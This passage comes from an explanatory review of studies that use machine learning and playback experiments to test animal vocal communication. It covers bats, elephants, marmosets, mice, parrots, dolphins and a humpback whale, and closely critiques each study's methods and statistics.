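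The bats may also get more information from the calls than the program did, because it used only one description of the sound and no timing. In *Bat vocal sequences enhance contextual information independently of syllable order*, Amit and Yovel (2023) studied whole sequences of syllables, using the same project's recordings of three females. A neural network turned each syllable into a list of numbers, and a statistical model learned to tell apart quarrels over food, space and mating. With seven syllables, it reached a balanced accuracy of 66%, against a chance level of 33%, and it generally did better with more syllables.

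Amit and Yovel suggest that this is because most syllables are ambiguous but a few are distinctive. Suppose that one syllable in ten identifies the situation. A sequence of seven then contains at least one such syllable 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% of the time.

They also shuffled the syllables within each sequence and retrained the model. The scores were identical, and they concluded that order adds no information about the situation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model had one internal state for each situation and every training sequence belonged to a single situation. Such a model essentially adds up the evidence from the separate syllables, and the total is the same in any order. The scores would probably have been identical even if the bats did order their syllables meaningfully. The shuffling test would be much more informative with a model that can use order.

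The neural network also contributed little to the overall score. When Amit and Yovel replaced its output with seven ordinary acoustic measurements, such as how the sound's energy is spread over time, balanced accuracy was 64%. They write that behavioural experiments, such as playback, are essential to show that any of these findings matter to the bats.

### Trying the method on toddlers

Yovel's group has since tested this kind of sound analysis on human toddlers, whose calls people partly understand. Mor Taub, Yovel and colleagues published the work in September 2026, and the Jerusalem Post describes it in *Israeli study uses babies to find why AI fails to truly understand*. The researchers took recordings of toddlers who could not yet fully speak and who were in distress, calling for a parent or asking for food. They grouped the recordings using a traditional acoustic method and two neural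 networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech.

The networks did better than the traditional method, but Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) reports that they sometimes grouped sounds with different meanings and separated sounds with the same meaning. None of the models captured the increasing urgency that people hear over a sequence of a toddler's calls.

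The toddler study's sample was small and included no bats, as Hayadan's *היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?* (2026) points out. Its result is also compatible with the 2016 fruit bat study, whose program learned from labels. Without labels, a program groups sounds by their largest differences, which could easily be differences between voices. The toddler study is therefore mainly a warning against sorting unlabelled recordings by similarity and assuming that each group has its own meaning.

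### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Three years earlier, Yovel and the biologist Oded Rechavi had set out what a real solution would require. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) names the task after the fictional doctor who learns to talk to animals, and describes three obstacles. First, a program can generate a new call without anyone knowing what situation the call belongs to, and people will judge it from a human point of view. Second, testing any meaning a program proposes requires measuring the animals' response in an experiment, which is difficult, and AI is prone to finding spurious correlations. Third, animals may communicate about only a few things, such as danger and courtship, which would leave little to talk about even with a perfect translation.

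Measuring the response is hard because an animal may respond in ways people can't see, or not outwardly respond at all. According to *Hacking animal communication with AI* (2023), an article about the essay, researchers also can't train the animals to respond, because the response might then reflect the training instead of natural communication. Using AI to score the animals' behaviour reintroduces the problem of spurious correlations, since the AI may count an irrelevant twitch as a response.

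To pass the challenge, a program must use the animal's own signals, as ScienceAlert explains, and work in more than one situation. *Researchers race to crack the code of animal communication with AI* (Klein, 2026) reports that the $10 million grand prize now attached to the challenge also requires the animal to respond without recognising that it is communicating with humans. This condition excludes many apparent successes, such as a pet responding to its owner's imitation of a meow because it has learned what follows.

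The prize's sponsor also gives $100,000 a year for partial progress. The 2025 award went to research on dolphins, and the 2026 award to research on zebra finches.

Recent bat studies meet at most some of the demands. *Vocal convergence during formation of social relationships in vampire bats*, published in November 2025, reports that social interactions made vampire bats' calls more similar, but notes that playback is still needed to establish whether the bats are changing their calls in response to what they hear. The horseshoe bat study did include playback, but it concerned only distress calls, and telling two calls apart is far simpler than holding a conversation.

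*Sex‐Specific Responses to Social Calls Shape Foraging Decisions in a Nectar‐Feeding Bat*, from October 2026, goes further in studying how the animals respond to calls. The researchers put loudspeakers in a room with two feeders and played alert calls, which the bats make when mildly agitated, and benign calls, which they make while roosting peacefully together. They used noise as a control and reversed the positions after each trial to rule out a preference for one corner. The calls influenced where the bats foraged, and the two sexes responded differently. But people had recorded these calls and already knew their context, so the experiment did not test a machine's decoding.

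None of this work passes the challenge. The robot honeybee arguably comes closer, because it uses the bees' own signal and some bees fly where it points. However, it can communicate only about food.

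## Elephant and marmoset calls: do they name the listener?

The fruit bat program could predict better than chance which bat a call was aimed at, but nobody had tested whether the bats could tell. *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern in wild elephants and tested whether the elephants could tell whom a call was aimed at. The hedge "name-like" in the title is needed because one of the team's checks failed.

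### Guessing the listener from a rumble

The most common elephant call is the rumble, a low sound that differs from one caller to another. The team studied three kinds. An elephant gives a contact rumble to get back in touch with a companion who is out of sight and more than about 50 metres away. She gives a greeting rumble when she comes within touching distance of another elephant, and a caregiving rumble while suckling, comforting or waking a calf. The recordings came from Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya, where researchers have followed the elephants for decades and recognise each one by its ears.

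The ground truth in this study is the identity of the listener. The listener is easy to identify for greeting and caregiving rumbles, because it is beside the caller. For a contact rumble, the team took the listener to be the only adult in the family who was apart from the caller, or the only elephant who answered or approached. One observer at each site made these judgements, mostly without video, so nobody could measure how often two observers would agree.

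It can be hard to decide what counts as an answer. Stoeger (2026), in *Methodological frameworks influence the classification and interpretation of temporal coordination*, applied three published methods to the same contact rumbles from semi-free elephants and reached different conclusions about whether the elephants were taking turns. Still, random mistakes in identifying the listener would have lowered the program's score, so they can't easily explain a success.

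Pardo and colleagues kept only the 469 calls whose listener they considered certain, from 101 callers to 117 listeners. They also knew the caller for 437 of these calls. They measured how strong each rumble was at different pitches and how this changed over time, then trained a random forest to predict the listener. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which classifies a call through a series of yes-or-no questions about its measurements. The forest's prediction is the answer that most trees reach. They divided the 437 calls into seven parts, trained the forest on six and tested it on the seventh, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

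The random forest picked the right listener for 27.5% of the calls. The team then shuffled the sound measurements among the calls and retrained the forest, repeating this 10,000 times. The shuffled runs averaged 8.0%, and none did as well as the real one. Because a few elephants received a large share of the calls, this average is higher than the score for guessing evenly among the 117 listeners, which would be below 1%. Always naming the elephant that received the most calls, 40 of the 469, would score 8.5%.

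The forest consistently got 42.0% of contact rumbles and 46.8% of caregiving rumbles right, but only 3.9% of greeting rumbles. The difference between contact and greeting rumbles fits the idea of names, since a name is much more useful for calling an elephant out of sight than for greeting one nearby. The caregiving rumbles fit less well, because the calf is already close. Pardo and colleagues suggest that mothers may be teaching calves their labels, or that calves find the labels comforting. Both are possible, but the team proposed these explanations after seeing the result.

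### When the caller's voice gives the listener away

The 27.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the caller's identity partly predicted the listener's in the data. Suppose the recordings include ten calls by one matriarch, nine to her daughter and one to her sister. A program that recognises the matriarch's voice and always answers "daughter" will be right for nine of the ten calls, even if the matriarch calls both in the same way.

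This effect could have been large, because the median caller in the study had only two listeners. A program that recognised such a caller every time and then guessed at random between her two listeners would be right half the time, well above 27.5%. As in the earlier example of the aggressive male bat, the permutation test can't detect this.

The team tested this by comparing calls from the same caller. If the forest had learned only voices, two calls by one elephant should be equally similar whether or not they were meant for the same listener. The researchers measured similarity by how often two calls ended up in the same final branch of a tree. They compared 1,105 pairs of calls from one caller to one listener with 179 pairs from one caller to two different listeners. Pairs with the same listener were more similar (p = 0.0003).

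To account for other explanations, the researchers compared only listeners who had the same type of relationship to the caller, since elephants rumble differently to dominant and subordinate companions. They used 12 types, based on sex, age, family and motherhood. Their statistical model also controlled for the situation and for calls recorded on the same day, which tend to sound alike. Two elephants accounted for a disproportionate number of calls, but leaving them out did not change the results.

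Pardo and colleagues report a modest effect, with a partial η² of 0.063. The listener accounted for about 6% of the variation in similarity between calls that the other factors left unexplained.

The similarity measure may also be biased, because it came from a random forest that the team had trained on all 469 calls to separate them by listener. Such forests tend to group their own training examples by category, so calls to the same listener might look somewhat similar even if the sounds contained no information about that listener. The team used a corrected version of the measure, which may remove much of this bias. A cleaner check would be to shuffle the listeners only among calls by the same caller and then repeat the whole analysis. Each caller would keep the same set of listeners, so the shuffled runs would show how well voice recognition alone could do.

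Even if calls do differ by listener, they may not name the listener. Rumbles vary with the caller's emotional state, and a mother may worry more about one daughter than another. Controlling for the 12 relationship types can't rule out this explanation, because two daughters of similar age would fall into the same category.

### One name for everybody, or one for each caller

People generally call a given person by the same name. If elephants do this too, a program trained on some elephants' calls to a particular female should recognise her "name" in another elephant's call. Pardo and colleagues tested this by keeping all the calls from one caller to one listener in the same part of the data, so the random forest had to predict the listener from other elephants' calls to her. It was right for 1.1% of the calls, while the shuffled runs averaged 1.4%.

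So the team did not show that callers share a name for a listener, but the test was very hard to pass. At least half of the 117 listeners had only one caller in the recordings. When that caller's calls to the listener were in the test set, the training set contained no calls to that listener, so the forest could not identify her. The training set could also include the same caller's calls to other elephants, in which case recognising the caller's voice would lead the forest to the wrong listener. A program could fail under these conditions even if elephants did share names, so the result is weak evidence against shared names.

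The measure of likeness, in contrast, showed that calls from different callers were more alike when addressed to the same listener than when addressed to different listeners (p = 0.001). However, the listener accounted for only 0.4% of the remaining variation in this comparison, and the concern about how the forest was trained applies here too. Pardo and colleagues call the evidence for shared labels "mixed", which seems slightly too favorable.

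The researchers also asked whether elephants address one another by imitation, as dolphins do when they copy the listener's signature whistle. Most human names are arbitrary and don't imitate the person. Of the 236 calls for which the team could tell whether the caller sounded more or less like the listener than usual, about 60% sounded less like the listener. The random forest identified the listener more often than the shuffled runs did, both for these calls (32.6% against 17.9%) and for the rest (20.1% against 7.7%), though recognition of the caller could have contributed to both scores. A second test, which compared pairs of calls, leaned towards imitation but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers conclude that elephants probably don't rely on imitation, but say that a definite answer would require recording each caller's full repertoire. The claim that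 elephant labels are arbitrary, which made the study sound like a discovery about language, is therefore among its less secure parts.

### Playing elephants calls that were meant for them

The playback experiment provides the best evidence in the study. The team played rumbles to 17 elephants in the Samburu area, nearly all of them adult females. Each elephant heard a call that a companion had originally addressed to her and, as a control, a call that the same companion had addressed to another elephant. Since the caller was the same, neither the caller's voice nor the listener's fondness for her could explain a difference in response.

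Most recordings served as the test for one elephant and the control for another, so an unusually exciting recording would have raised the response in both conditions. No recording served as the same condition for two elephants, which guards against pseudoreplication. The researchers balanced the order of the trials and waited at least a week between them. They hid the loudspeaker about 50 metres from the subject and made sure the real caller was out of sight and more than 180 metres away, so that the subject would not hear a call from an elephant she could see was silent. The observers did not know which trials were tests until they had scored all the recordings.

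| Response | Test compared with control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the loudspeaker | 8.77 times as likely at any given moment | 0.009 |
| Calling back | 7.45 times as likely at any given moment | 0.005 |
| Number of calls in ten minutes | 2.41 times as many | about 0.01 |
| Becoming vigilant | 2.07 times as likely at any given moment | 0.08 |
| Change in time spent vigilant | No clear difference | 0.81 |

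The first two ratios are large, but 17 elephants can't fix them precisely. Pardo and colleagues give a test statistic of 6.8 for approaching, from which one can work out a rough margin of error on the logarithmic scale:

standard error ≈ ln(8.77) / √6.8 ≈ 0.83

95% range ≈ exp(2.17 ± 1.96 × 0.83) ≈ 1.7 to 45

The elephants almost certainly approached more readily when the call had been meant for them, but the size of the effect could be anywhere from less than double to more than fortyfold. The team did not correct for testing several responses. With five responses, a strict correction would require p to be below 0.01. The results for approaching and calling back meet that threshold, and the result for the number of calls is right at it.

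One elephant, R26, called eight times and approached the loudspeaker in the test trial, but called only once and stayed where she was in the control. Another clearly reacted more strongly to the control. One exception among so few animals is unsurprising, particularly since the researchers could not ensure that each test call contained a label. That uncertainty also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because an elephant who ignores a call meant for her may have heard one without a label.

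The playback also compensates for some of the weaknesses in the statistics. Elephants could not have told the two kinds of call apart if the calls were the same, whatever the random forest had learned. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the rumbles contain something specific to the listener and that elephants use it. They might be hearing a label or the tone that a particular companion takes with them.

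### Marmosets on either side of a barrier

Marmosets are small monkeys that live in family groups and exchange high-pitched "phee" calls when they can't see one another. Oren, Shapira and colleagues, in *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates* (2024), studied ten of them from three families. They put two monkeys in a room, let them see each other, then placed a barrier between them. They recorded 53,993 calls from different pairings, more than a hundred times as many as in the elephant study.

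The researchers chose the partner, so they knew which monkey was behind the barrier, but they had to assume that every call was meant for that monkey. They acknowledge that some calls were probably meant for others, which would make the program's scores lower than they should be.

With so many calls, the team could train separate random forests for each caller, using equal numbers of calls to each partner. As in the fruit bat study, this controls for the caller's voice from the start. The score is the same kind as in the chiffchaff study, so guessing gives 50%. It averaged 80% over the ten monkeys and reached 94% for one, Adonis.

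All the calls in a session went to the same partner, so the program might have learned to recognise the session rather than the partner. The researchers left out one session at a time, trained the program on the rest and tested it on the missing one. The scores did not differ significantly from the earlier ones, so something about the calls to a given partner persisted from one session to another.

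In the playback experiment, Oren and colleagues replaced one of the monkeys with a computer that answered the other monkey's phee calls with recorded ones. Some of the recorded calls had originally been directed at that monkey, and others at different monkeys. All three monkeys tested were more likely to answer calls directed at them, and in the pooled data they were about four times as likely to do so at any given moment. The pooled tests treat 20 sessions from three animals almost as if they came from 20 animals, but the difference also appeared in each monkey separately. The elephant team matched the two kinds of recording by caller, but the main text of the marmoset paper does not describe doing this. If the calls directed at a monkey came more often from its own family, some of the difference could reflect a preference for certain callers.

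The team then used its random forest classifiers to infer whom the monkeys were addressing when they answered. Adonis and Baloo tended to answer with calls appropriate to the monkey in the recording. But Bolt tended to answer recordings of certain family members with calls that the classifiers labelled as directed at Bhumi, the dominant female. Oren and colleagues suggest that he was following a different strategy. That is possible, but classification errors would produce the same result.

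Marmosets seem to offer better evidence than elephants that different callers use the same label for a given listener. Marmosets' calls to the same listener were more alike when the callers were from the same family. Family members' calls were also more alike when directed at the same listener than at different ones. In two of the families, the monkeys were unrelated and had met as adults, so shared genes can't explain the similarity. The researchers infer that the monkeys learned from one another.

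Both comparisons have a weakness. Members of a family might sound alike whomever they address, which would explain the first result. The second, like the elephant study, measured similarity with random forests trained to tell listeners apart. It would be more convincing to train a program on the calls of all but one member of a family and test it on the calls of the remaining one. The elephants' calls failed essentially this test, but the marmoset data are far better suited to it.

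### The dispute over the marmosets

Kelly Jaakkola, a cognitive psychologist at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida, published a critique, "Do marmosets really have names?" According to notes for an interview on Play Podcasts, she considers the computer methods sound but thinks another explanation fits the data better. Live Science's *Do other animals call each other by name?* (2026) reports two of her points, that the program identified the listener correctly only 16% to 61% of the time and that the marmosets may have been imitating each other's calls.

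The low accuracy is the weaker objection. Guessing would be right 25% of the time with four possible listeners and 10% with ten, so a score of 16% is worse than chance in the first case and better in the second. Accuracy could also be low because calls, like human sentences, might contain a name only occasionally.

Imitation is a more serious possibility. People talking to each other often drift towards the same accent or speed, and marmosets also adjust their calls to their companions. If Adonis sounds slightly more like whichever monkey he is talking to, his calls will differ by listener without containing a name. The leave-one-session-out test would not reveal this, because he would drift the same way each time he met the same partner. After about the first 20 calls of a session, the program became steadily better at identifying the partner, as it would if the caller were gradually adapting.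 Oren and colleagues suggest instead that the caller may have been unsure at first who was behind the barrier.

The marmoset researchers also tested whether callers were imitating their partners. If Adonis were imitating Ella when he called to her, a program trained on his calls should also recognise Ella's calls to him. It did much worse on those, but that could be because it had not been trained on her voice. The program also did no better on the partner's calls than on other monkeys' calls, which is better evidence against close imitation. The test might still miss a small shift towards the partner's calls.

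Oren and Omer (2025) replied in an article with the same main title as the study, *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*. They argue that the labels are learned, arbitrary and not derived from the listener's own calls, and that this sort of adjustment, called vocal accommodation, does not explain the results. They also argue that the stable match between calls and individuals shows that the caller has an internal representation of who the other monkey is. The data don't require that last conclusion, because a monkey could learn to call differently around different companions with very little mental processing linking the companion to the call.

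### Recognising a group instead of an individual

In *Ultrasonic signals support a large-scale communication landscape in wild mice*, Perrier, Lego and colleagues (2025) used a classifier and playback to study a simpler question, whether the calls of wild African striped mice reveal the caller's family group. They recorded and classified 122,619 ultrasonic calls. The seven call types came from an earlier experiment with captive mice, *A cooperatively breeding mouse shows flexible use of its vocal repertoire*, in which software sorted calls into 27 clusters and the researchers merged similar ones by eye. In the wild study, a neural network assigned 18,213 calls to the right one of three family groups 74.9% of the time. It did no better than chance on the background noise from just before each call, so it wasn't relying on the sound of each nest, although echoes of the calls could still have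 helped. The researchers couldn't tell which mouse was calling, so they couldn't test the network on new mice, and it might have learned to recognise a few talkative mice rather than features shared by each group. They then played calls to 23 mice. Strangers' calls sent mice back to the nest bush in 40% of trials and made them vigilant for about 19 seconds longer. Neighbours' calls made them vigilant for 11 seconds longer, and calls from their own group had no significant effect. The strangers' calls came from captive mice, which may have been in a different state of arousal, so the difference between neighbours and the mice's own group is more reliable evidence.

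### What would make a call a name

The elephant and marmoset studies both provide evidence that calls are specific to the listener, and in both species the animals respond to the difference. But a name must meet further criteria. According to Live Science, Jaakkola and colleagues proposed three minimum criteria in July 2026. The call must refer to one particular individual and stand for that individual in the user's mind, and at least two animals must associate it with that individual. By these criteria, Jaakkola considers bottlenose dolphins the strongest case and thinks more research is needed on whether elephant, marmoset and parrot calls are symbols.

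Pet parrots show why a call that is specific to one listener isn't necessarily a name. In *Name use by companion parrots*, Benedict, Groiss and colleagues (2026) collected owners' reports on the words and phrases of 884 birds, 413 of which said names. Some reportedly used the right name for each dog or person in the house. Others did something closer to what elephants might be doing. A bird might say its own name to everyone while mimicking a different person's voice for each listener. A random forest could probably learn to identify the listener from recordings of that bird, and the listener could tell too, but the only name in them is the parrot's. Benedict and colleagues conclude that nobody has found unequivocal use of names among wild animals, and point out that researchers haven't been able to isolate the part of an elephant's rumble that identifies the listener.

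Robert Barton, an evolutionary biologist at Durham University, went further and called it "fanciful" to infer labels or names from the elephant data. He suggests that elephants might learn by association which sounds go with which individuals, and that social reinforcement could spread these sounds. This may not be a rival explanation of the playbacks, since a child could learn what her own name means in much the same way. His objection is stronger against the claim that the results are evidence about how language or symbolic thought evolved, because an elephant can learn to come when she hears a certain sound without thinking of it as standing for her.

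One way to separate the two is to test an animal that is neither the caller nor the one named. If a sound stands for a particular elephant, a third elephant should connect it with her even when she is absent. Pardo and colleagues say such experiments must wait until someone can isolate the labels. *Do great apes know each other's names?* (2026) describes a version for captive apes, whose names are known because their caretakers chose them. The researchers played each ape the name of a member of its group and used eye tracking to see whether it connected the name with the right picture. They found only limited evidence that apes make this connection, and drew no strong conclusion about whether apes understand the names.

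## Dolphin whistles and a humpback's contact call: reading an animal's response

The bottlenose dolphin, Jaakkola's strongest candidate for an animal with names, is hard to test. People watching a group of dolphins usually can't tell which one whistled, and much of the others' response happens out of sight.

In Sarasota Bay, Florida, researchers solve the first problem by briefly catching wild dolphins for health checks and attaching an underwater microphone to each one's forehead with a suction cup. *How dolphins communicate* (Sayigh, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 such sessions with 324 dolphins. About 85% of the whistles a dolphin makes during these checks are its signature whistle, a pattern of rising and falling pitch distinctive to that dolphin. Melba and David Caldwell discovered signature whistles in captive dolphins in the 1960s, and Sayigh and her colleagues later confirmed that wild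 dolphins also use them when swimming undisturbed.

### Do signature whistles work as identity labels?

A distinctive whistle carries information about the caller, but only a playback can show that other dolphins use that information. *What's in a voice?* describes two earlier experiments in which researchers played whistles to dolphins during the health checks and measured how far they turned towards the loudspeaker. The dolphins turned more for the whistles of relatives than for those of unrelated dolphins they also knew. They did so even in the second experiment, where the researchers had removed all potential voice cues and kept only the pattern of pitch. The team then played relatives' other whistles, which contain the voice but not the signature. According to Sayigh, the dolphins did not use voice cues. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, but together the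 experiments suggest that the pattern of pitch conveys identity.

*Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin* raises the simpler possibility that dolphins respond to how familiar a whistle is, without knowing who makes it. The unrelated dolphins in these experiments were familiar too, which makes this explanation weaker but doesn't rule it out, because a mother has presumably heard her own calf's whistle far more often than any other dolphin's.

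Dolphins also copy one another's signature whistles (King, Sayigh and colleagues, 2013, *Vocal copying of individually distinctive signature whistles in bottlenose dolphins*). Sayigh compares this to calling someone by name. If she is right, a dolphin that hears its own whistle from a loudspeaker should react as if a companion were calling. The Sarasota team ran 21 such trials, and the dolphin approached in 76% of those where the researchers could see its response. But it could also have approached out of curiosity at hearing itself. The evidence that signature whistles work as identity labels is good, though *From emotional signals to symbols* notes that some researchers have challenged whether such whistles exist. Separate tests, like those on zebra finches and Japanese tits, are needed to find out whether a whistle brings a particular dolphin to the listener's mind.

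### Whistles that many dolphins share

About half the whistles of free-swimming Sarasota dolphins are not signature whistles, and researchers long thought of these as fairly random. Around 2017, Sayigh noticed one with an unusual flat tone in the middle, then found a second dolphin using it. "I kind of thought I was going a little bonkers," she told Kemeny (2025), in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?*

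Her team's 2025 preprint, *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, lists 22 shared types. At least 25 dolphins have produced the type called NSWA, and at least 35 have produced NSWB, the one with the flat tone. This kind of sharing also occurs outside Sarasota. In *Five members of a mixed-sex group of bottlenose dolphins*, Jones, Daniels and colleagues (2020) found a whistle shared by five US Navy dolphins that had lived together for at least 21 years.

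Machine learning played little part in this discovery. People sort the whistles by looking at plots of pitch against time. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *One researcher, 15,000 whistles* describes a research assistant who classified about 15,000 of them in five months. The team is developing AI methods to help. A program trained on her labels would be faster, but it would still sort the whistles into her categories.

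To find out what the shared whistles do, the team plays them to free-swimming dolphins from an underwater loudspeaker, films the response with a drone and records any reply. Janet Mann, who studies dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, says in National Geographic's *How female dolphins know which males to avoid* that such experiments need good weather, the right dolphins in the right position relative to the boat, a drone overhead and working sound equipment, all at the same time. The drone is useful because dolphins can respond without calling back. In the Shark Bay experiment, females made no vocal reply to recordings of males' whistles, but the researchers saw a clear response in their behaviour.

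### Six swims away from a loudspeaker

Sayigh, Janik and colleagues (2024) gave the number of trials in an earlier data record with the same title as the preprint.

| Whistle played | Trials | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The dolphin's own signature whistle | 21 | Approached in 76% of observed trials |
| NSWA | 8 | Avoided the sound in all 6 observed trials |
| NSWB | 8 | Varied; the dolphin replied with NSWB in 2 trials |

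The team suggests that NSWA is an alarm. Dolphins avoided the whistle in six out of six trials, but this would happen about one time in twenty even if they avoided it only 61% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The preprint reports only that a majority of responses to NSWA were negative, so either later trials were less uniform or the team scored the responses differently.

The difference between NSWA and a dolphin's own whistle is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the researchers saw the response in all 21 control trials, so that 16 dolphins approached and 5 did not. Adding the six NSWA trials gives 27 trials, 11 of them without an approach. If the type of whistle made no difference, the probability that all six NSWA trials would fall among those 11 is

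C(11, 6) / C(27, 6) = 462 / 296,010 ≈ 0.0016.

But a dolphin's own signature whistle is unusually attractive to it, so this comparison can't distinguish an alarm from a whistle that dolphins merely dislike. NSWB is a more useful comparison because it came from the same kind of equipment and dolphins did not consistently flee it. That makes it less likely that they were just avoiding the boat and loudspeaker.

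Loudness is harder to rule out as an explanation for the avoidance. The preprint reports that the level of sound reaching the dolphins significantly affected how strongly they responded. According to *Dolphins use whistles to communicate in what scientists believe is specialized language* (2025), the early, louder playbacks drove dolphins away, and the team then turned the volume down. It would help to know how many of the six avoidance responses came before that change. Dolphins also avoid sounds that contain no message. A study described by UC Santa Cruz found that they strongly and persistently avoided military sonar at far lower levels than regulators had predicted.

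Jason Bruck, a biologist who did not take part in the Sarasota work, told Kemeny that a dolphin that swims away might be alarmed, offended or startled by the volume. If the whistle is an alarm, dolphins should flee even when it is quiet, whoever gives it. If it is an insult, the response should depend on who is listening, and perhaps on who seems to be whistling. Sayigh calls the alarm reading a reasonable starting hypothesis, and six observations are enough to support a starting hypothesis.

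The evidence that NSWB is a "query" is weaker. The best support for this reading is when dolphins produce the whistle. In one trial, the team played the signature whistles of two closely bonded males while the two were swimming together, and heard NSWB in return, which the researchers jokingly called the "WTF" whistle. They argue that a query should draw different responses from different dolphins, since males may want to investigate something unfamiliar while females with calves may not. This is plausible, but a hypothesis that predicts varied responses is very hard to refute with eight trials. In 2026 Sayigh described the whistle as a possible expression of surprise. Researchers could test the two readings by checking whether other dolphins tend to answer the whistle, as they should if it is a question but need not if it is an exclamation.

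BBC Science Focus' *Scientists have almost cracked the secret language of animals* left out some of this uncertainty. It reported that NSWB made the dolphins "swim closer to investigate", whereas the responses in the preprint varied.

### What DolphinGemma does

The best-known AI model for dolphins, Google's *DolphinGemma*, comes from a different project and covers a different species. According to Google's announcement, it has about 400 million parameters and was trained on the Wild Dolphin Project's recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas. It converts sound into a sequence of units, predicts which units are likely to come next, and turns its predictions back into sound. It works much like a language model that continues a sentence, except that nobody can interpret the sequences of dolphin sounds.

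When researchers used an early version of the model to generate dolphin-like sounds, about half of the output was ocean noise. The rest included convincing whistles and burst pulses, the rapid trains of clicks that dolphins often make in fights. Thad Starner of Georgia Tech and Google DeepMind had struggled to synthesise one variety of burst pulse with ordinary programs. He told Scientific American (*Google Is Training AI to Speak Dolphin*) that he danced around the room when he heard the result. It sounded right to someone who knows dolphins well, but researchers had not tested how dolphins would respond to it.

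In Scientific American's *Building an LLM for Dolphin Chatter*, Starner says that if the model keeps continuing a certain sound in the same way, the researchers would look for that sequence in 40 years of data and see what the dolphins were doing. This could reveal a link between sound and behaviour that people had missed. But Starner talks about first training the model "on everything", in which case the same recordings would both suggest the pattern and confirm it. For a held-out test, the team would need to leave some years of recordings out of training.

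None of these accounts reports playing DolphinGemma's output to dolphins. The project has a device for two-way interaction, called CHAT, but Google describes it as a separate effort that uses artificial whistles unlike natural ones. Divers pass each other a scarf while playing the whistle assigned to it, in the hope that a watching dolphin will imitate the sound to get the scarf. If that works, it will show that dolphins can learn a label people have taught them, but we would learn little about what their own whistles mean.

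In September 2026 the same group still wrote of two-way communication as a future possibility. *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (Kohlsdorf, Herzing and Starner, 2026) uses a method that biologists use to line up DNA or protein sequences to find recurring patterns in dolphin recordings. The model *Dolph2Vec* (2026), another tool for finding structure, classifies whistles well, but its developers acknowledge that it uses only sound, without the behaviour and surroundings needed to interpret function.

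### Twenty minutes with a humpback

On 19 August 2021, in Southeast Alaska, an adult female humpback whale called Twain answered a loudspeaker at length. McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) describe the exchange in *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*. They played a "whup", a short call that researchers think humpbacks use to stay in contact. They had recorded it the day before from a scattered group of nine whales that included Twain.

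The team listened for 20 minutes and heard no whups. It then broadcast the recording 38 times over 20 minutes. The first three broadcasts came at random times, before Twain had called, and the experimenters timed the rest in response to her calls. She called 36 times and stayed within about 100 metres of the boat for most of that period. The team heard no whups in the 20 minutes after the broadcasts.

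Four observers on the upper deck recorded Twain's behaviour without knowing the playback plan, and the two people running the playback could not see what she was doing at the surface. The team used the observers' notes to divide the exchange into three phases. During "engagement", Twain stayed close and breathed normally. During "agitation", she gave three wheezy, forceful blows, which researchers take as signs of excitement or distress in humpbacks. During "disengagement", she turned and swam away.

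McCowan and colleagues then compared the timing of the calls across these phases. For each pair, they took the pause before the broadcast and the pause before Twain's next call, and counted a match if the shorter pause made up at least 41% of the total. For example, if the loudspeaker sounded 10 seconds after Twain called, her next call would count as a match if it came 14 seconds later (42%) but not if it came 15 seconds later (40%). They reported that matches were 9.9 times more likely during engagement than during agitation. The analysis was a logistic regression, which normally yields a ratio of odds, so the difference in probability may be smaller than that figure suggests. A rise in probability from 25% to 77%, for instance, would make the odds about ten times as high.

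The team took the matching as evidence that Twain was coordinating her calls with the loudspeaker, but the experimenters were also coordinating their broadcasts with her. Suppose Twain called every 20 seconds and ignored the broadcasts. An experimenter who got used to her rhythm and answered halfway between her calls would make every pause 10 seconds long, a perfect match. If she then became irregular, the matches would disappear. The experimenters' turn-taking could also explain the nearly equal totals of 38 and 36.

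Twain also called after shorter pauses when she was directly answering a broadcast than at other times. But some of the other pauses included surfacing to breathe, which the team thought probably disrupted her calling. Surfacing between two calls would lengthen the pause whether or not she was in a conversation. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 randomised versions of the data and concluded that the difference was not spurious. As with the bat and elephant classifiers, randomising the data can rule out chance, but it can't rule out a confound such as breathing.

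The team chose all of these analyses after the event. It examined several features of the calls and settled on the pauses because Twain's distance and direction from the microphones distorted the pitch measurements. The team also chose the cut-off for a match, though it got a similar result from a measure without one. Planning an analysis in advance leaves less room to find a pattern by trying several methods.

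The comparison with the previous day is even weaker. It rests on six whups, with at most five pauses between them, and the researchers could not tell whether one whale made them all or several were calling to each other. These whups were further apart than Twain's were during the playback, but two days differ in many ways besides the use of a loudspeaker. McCowan and colleagues say this was only a limited control.

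Twain was still very probably responding to the loudspeaker. The whale, which was near the boat, was silent before the playback, called dozens of times during it and fell silent again afterwards. Fifteen playbacks of archived whups on other days had drawn no response, so this was a rare success, but a coincidence lasting 36 calls is hard to believe.

### One recording is not thirty-eight

The exchange involved one whale and one recording. McCowan and colleagues don't know whose call they played, and it may have been Twain's own. She might have been answering a companion, reacting to a strange copy of her own call, or investigating a whup that sounded odd because the loudspeaker lost some of its low frequencies. Playing the same recording 38 times doesn't help distinguish these possibilities.

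This problem is called pseudoreplication, and the ornithologist Donald Kroodsma made it famous in a 1989 critique of birdsong playbacks. Suppose a researcher plays one local song and one foreign song to 20 sparrows, and most respond more strongly to the local one. That is good evidence about those two recordings but poor evidence about local and foreign songs in general, because the sample has only one song of each kind, however many birds hear them. The sparrows might have responded more strongly to the local recording because it was cleaner or came from a more aggressive male.

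The cost can be calculated. Say that responses vary between recordings with variance *r*, and between broadcasts of the same recording with variance *b*. The average response to *n* broadcasts then has variance

r + b/n if all of them use one recording, and

(r + b)/n if each uses a new one.

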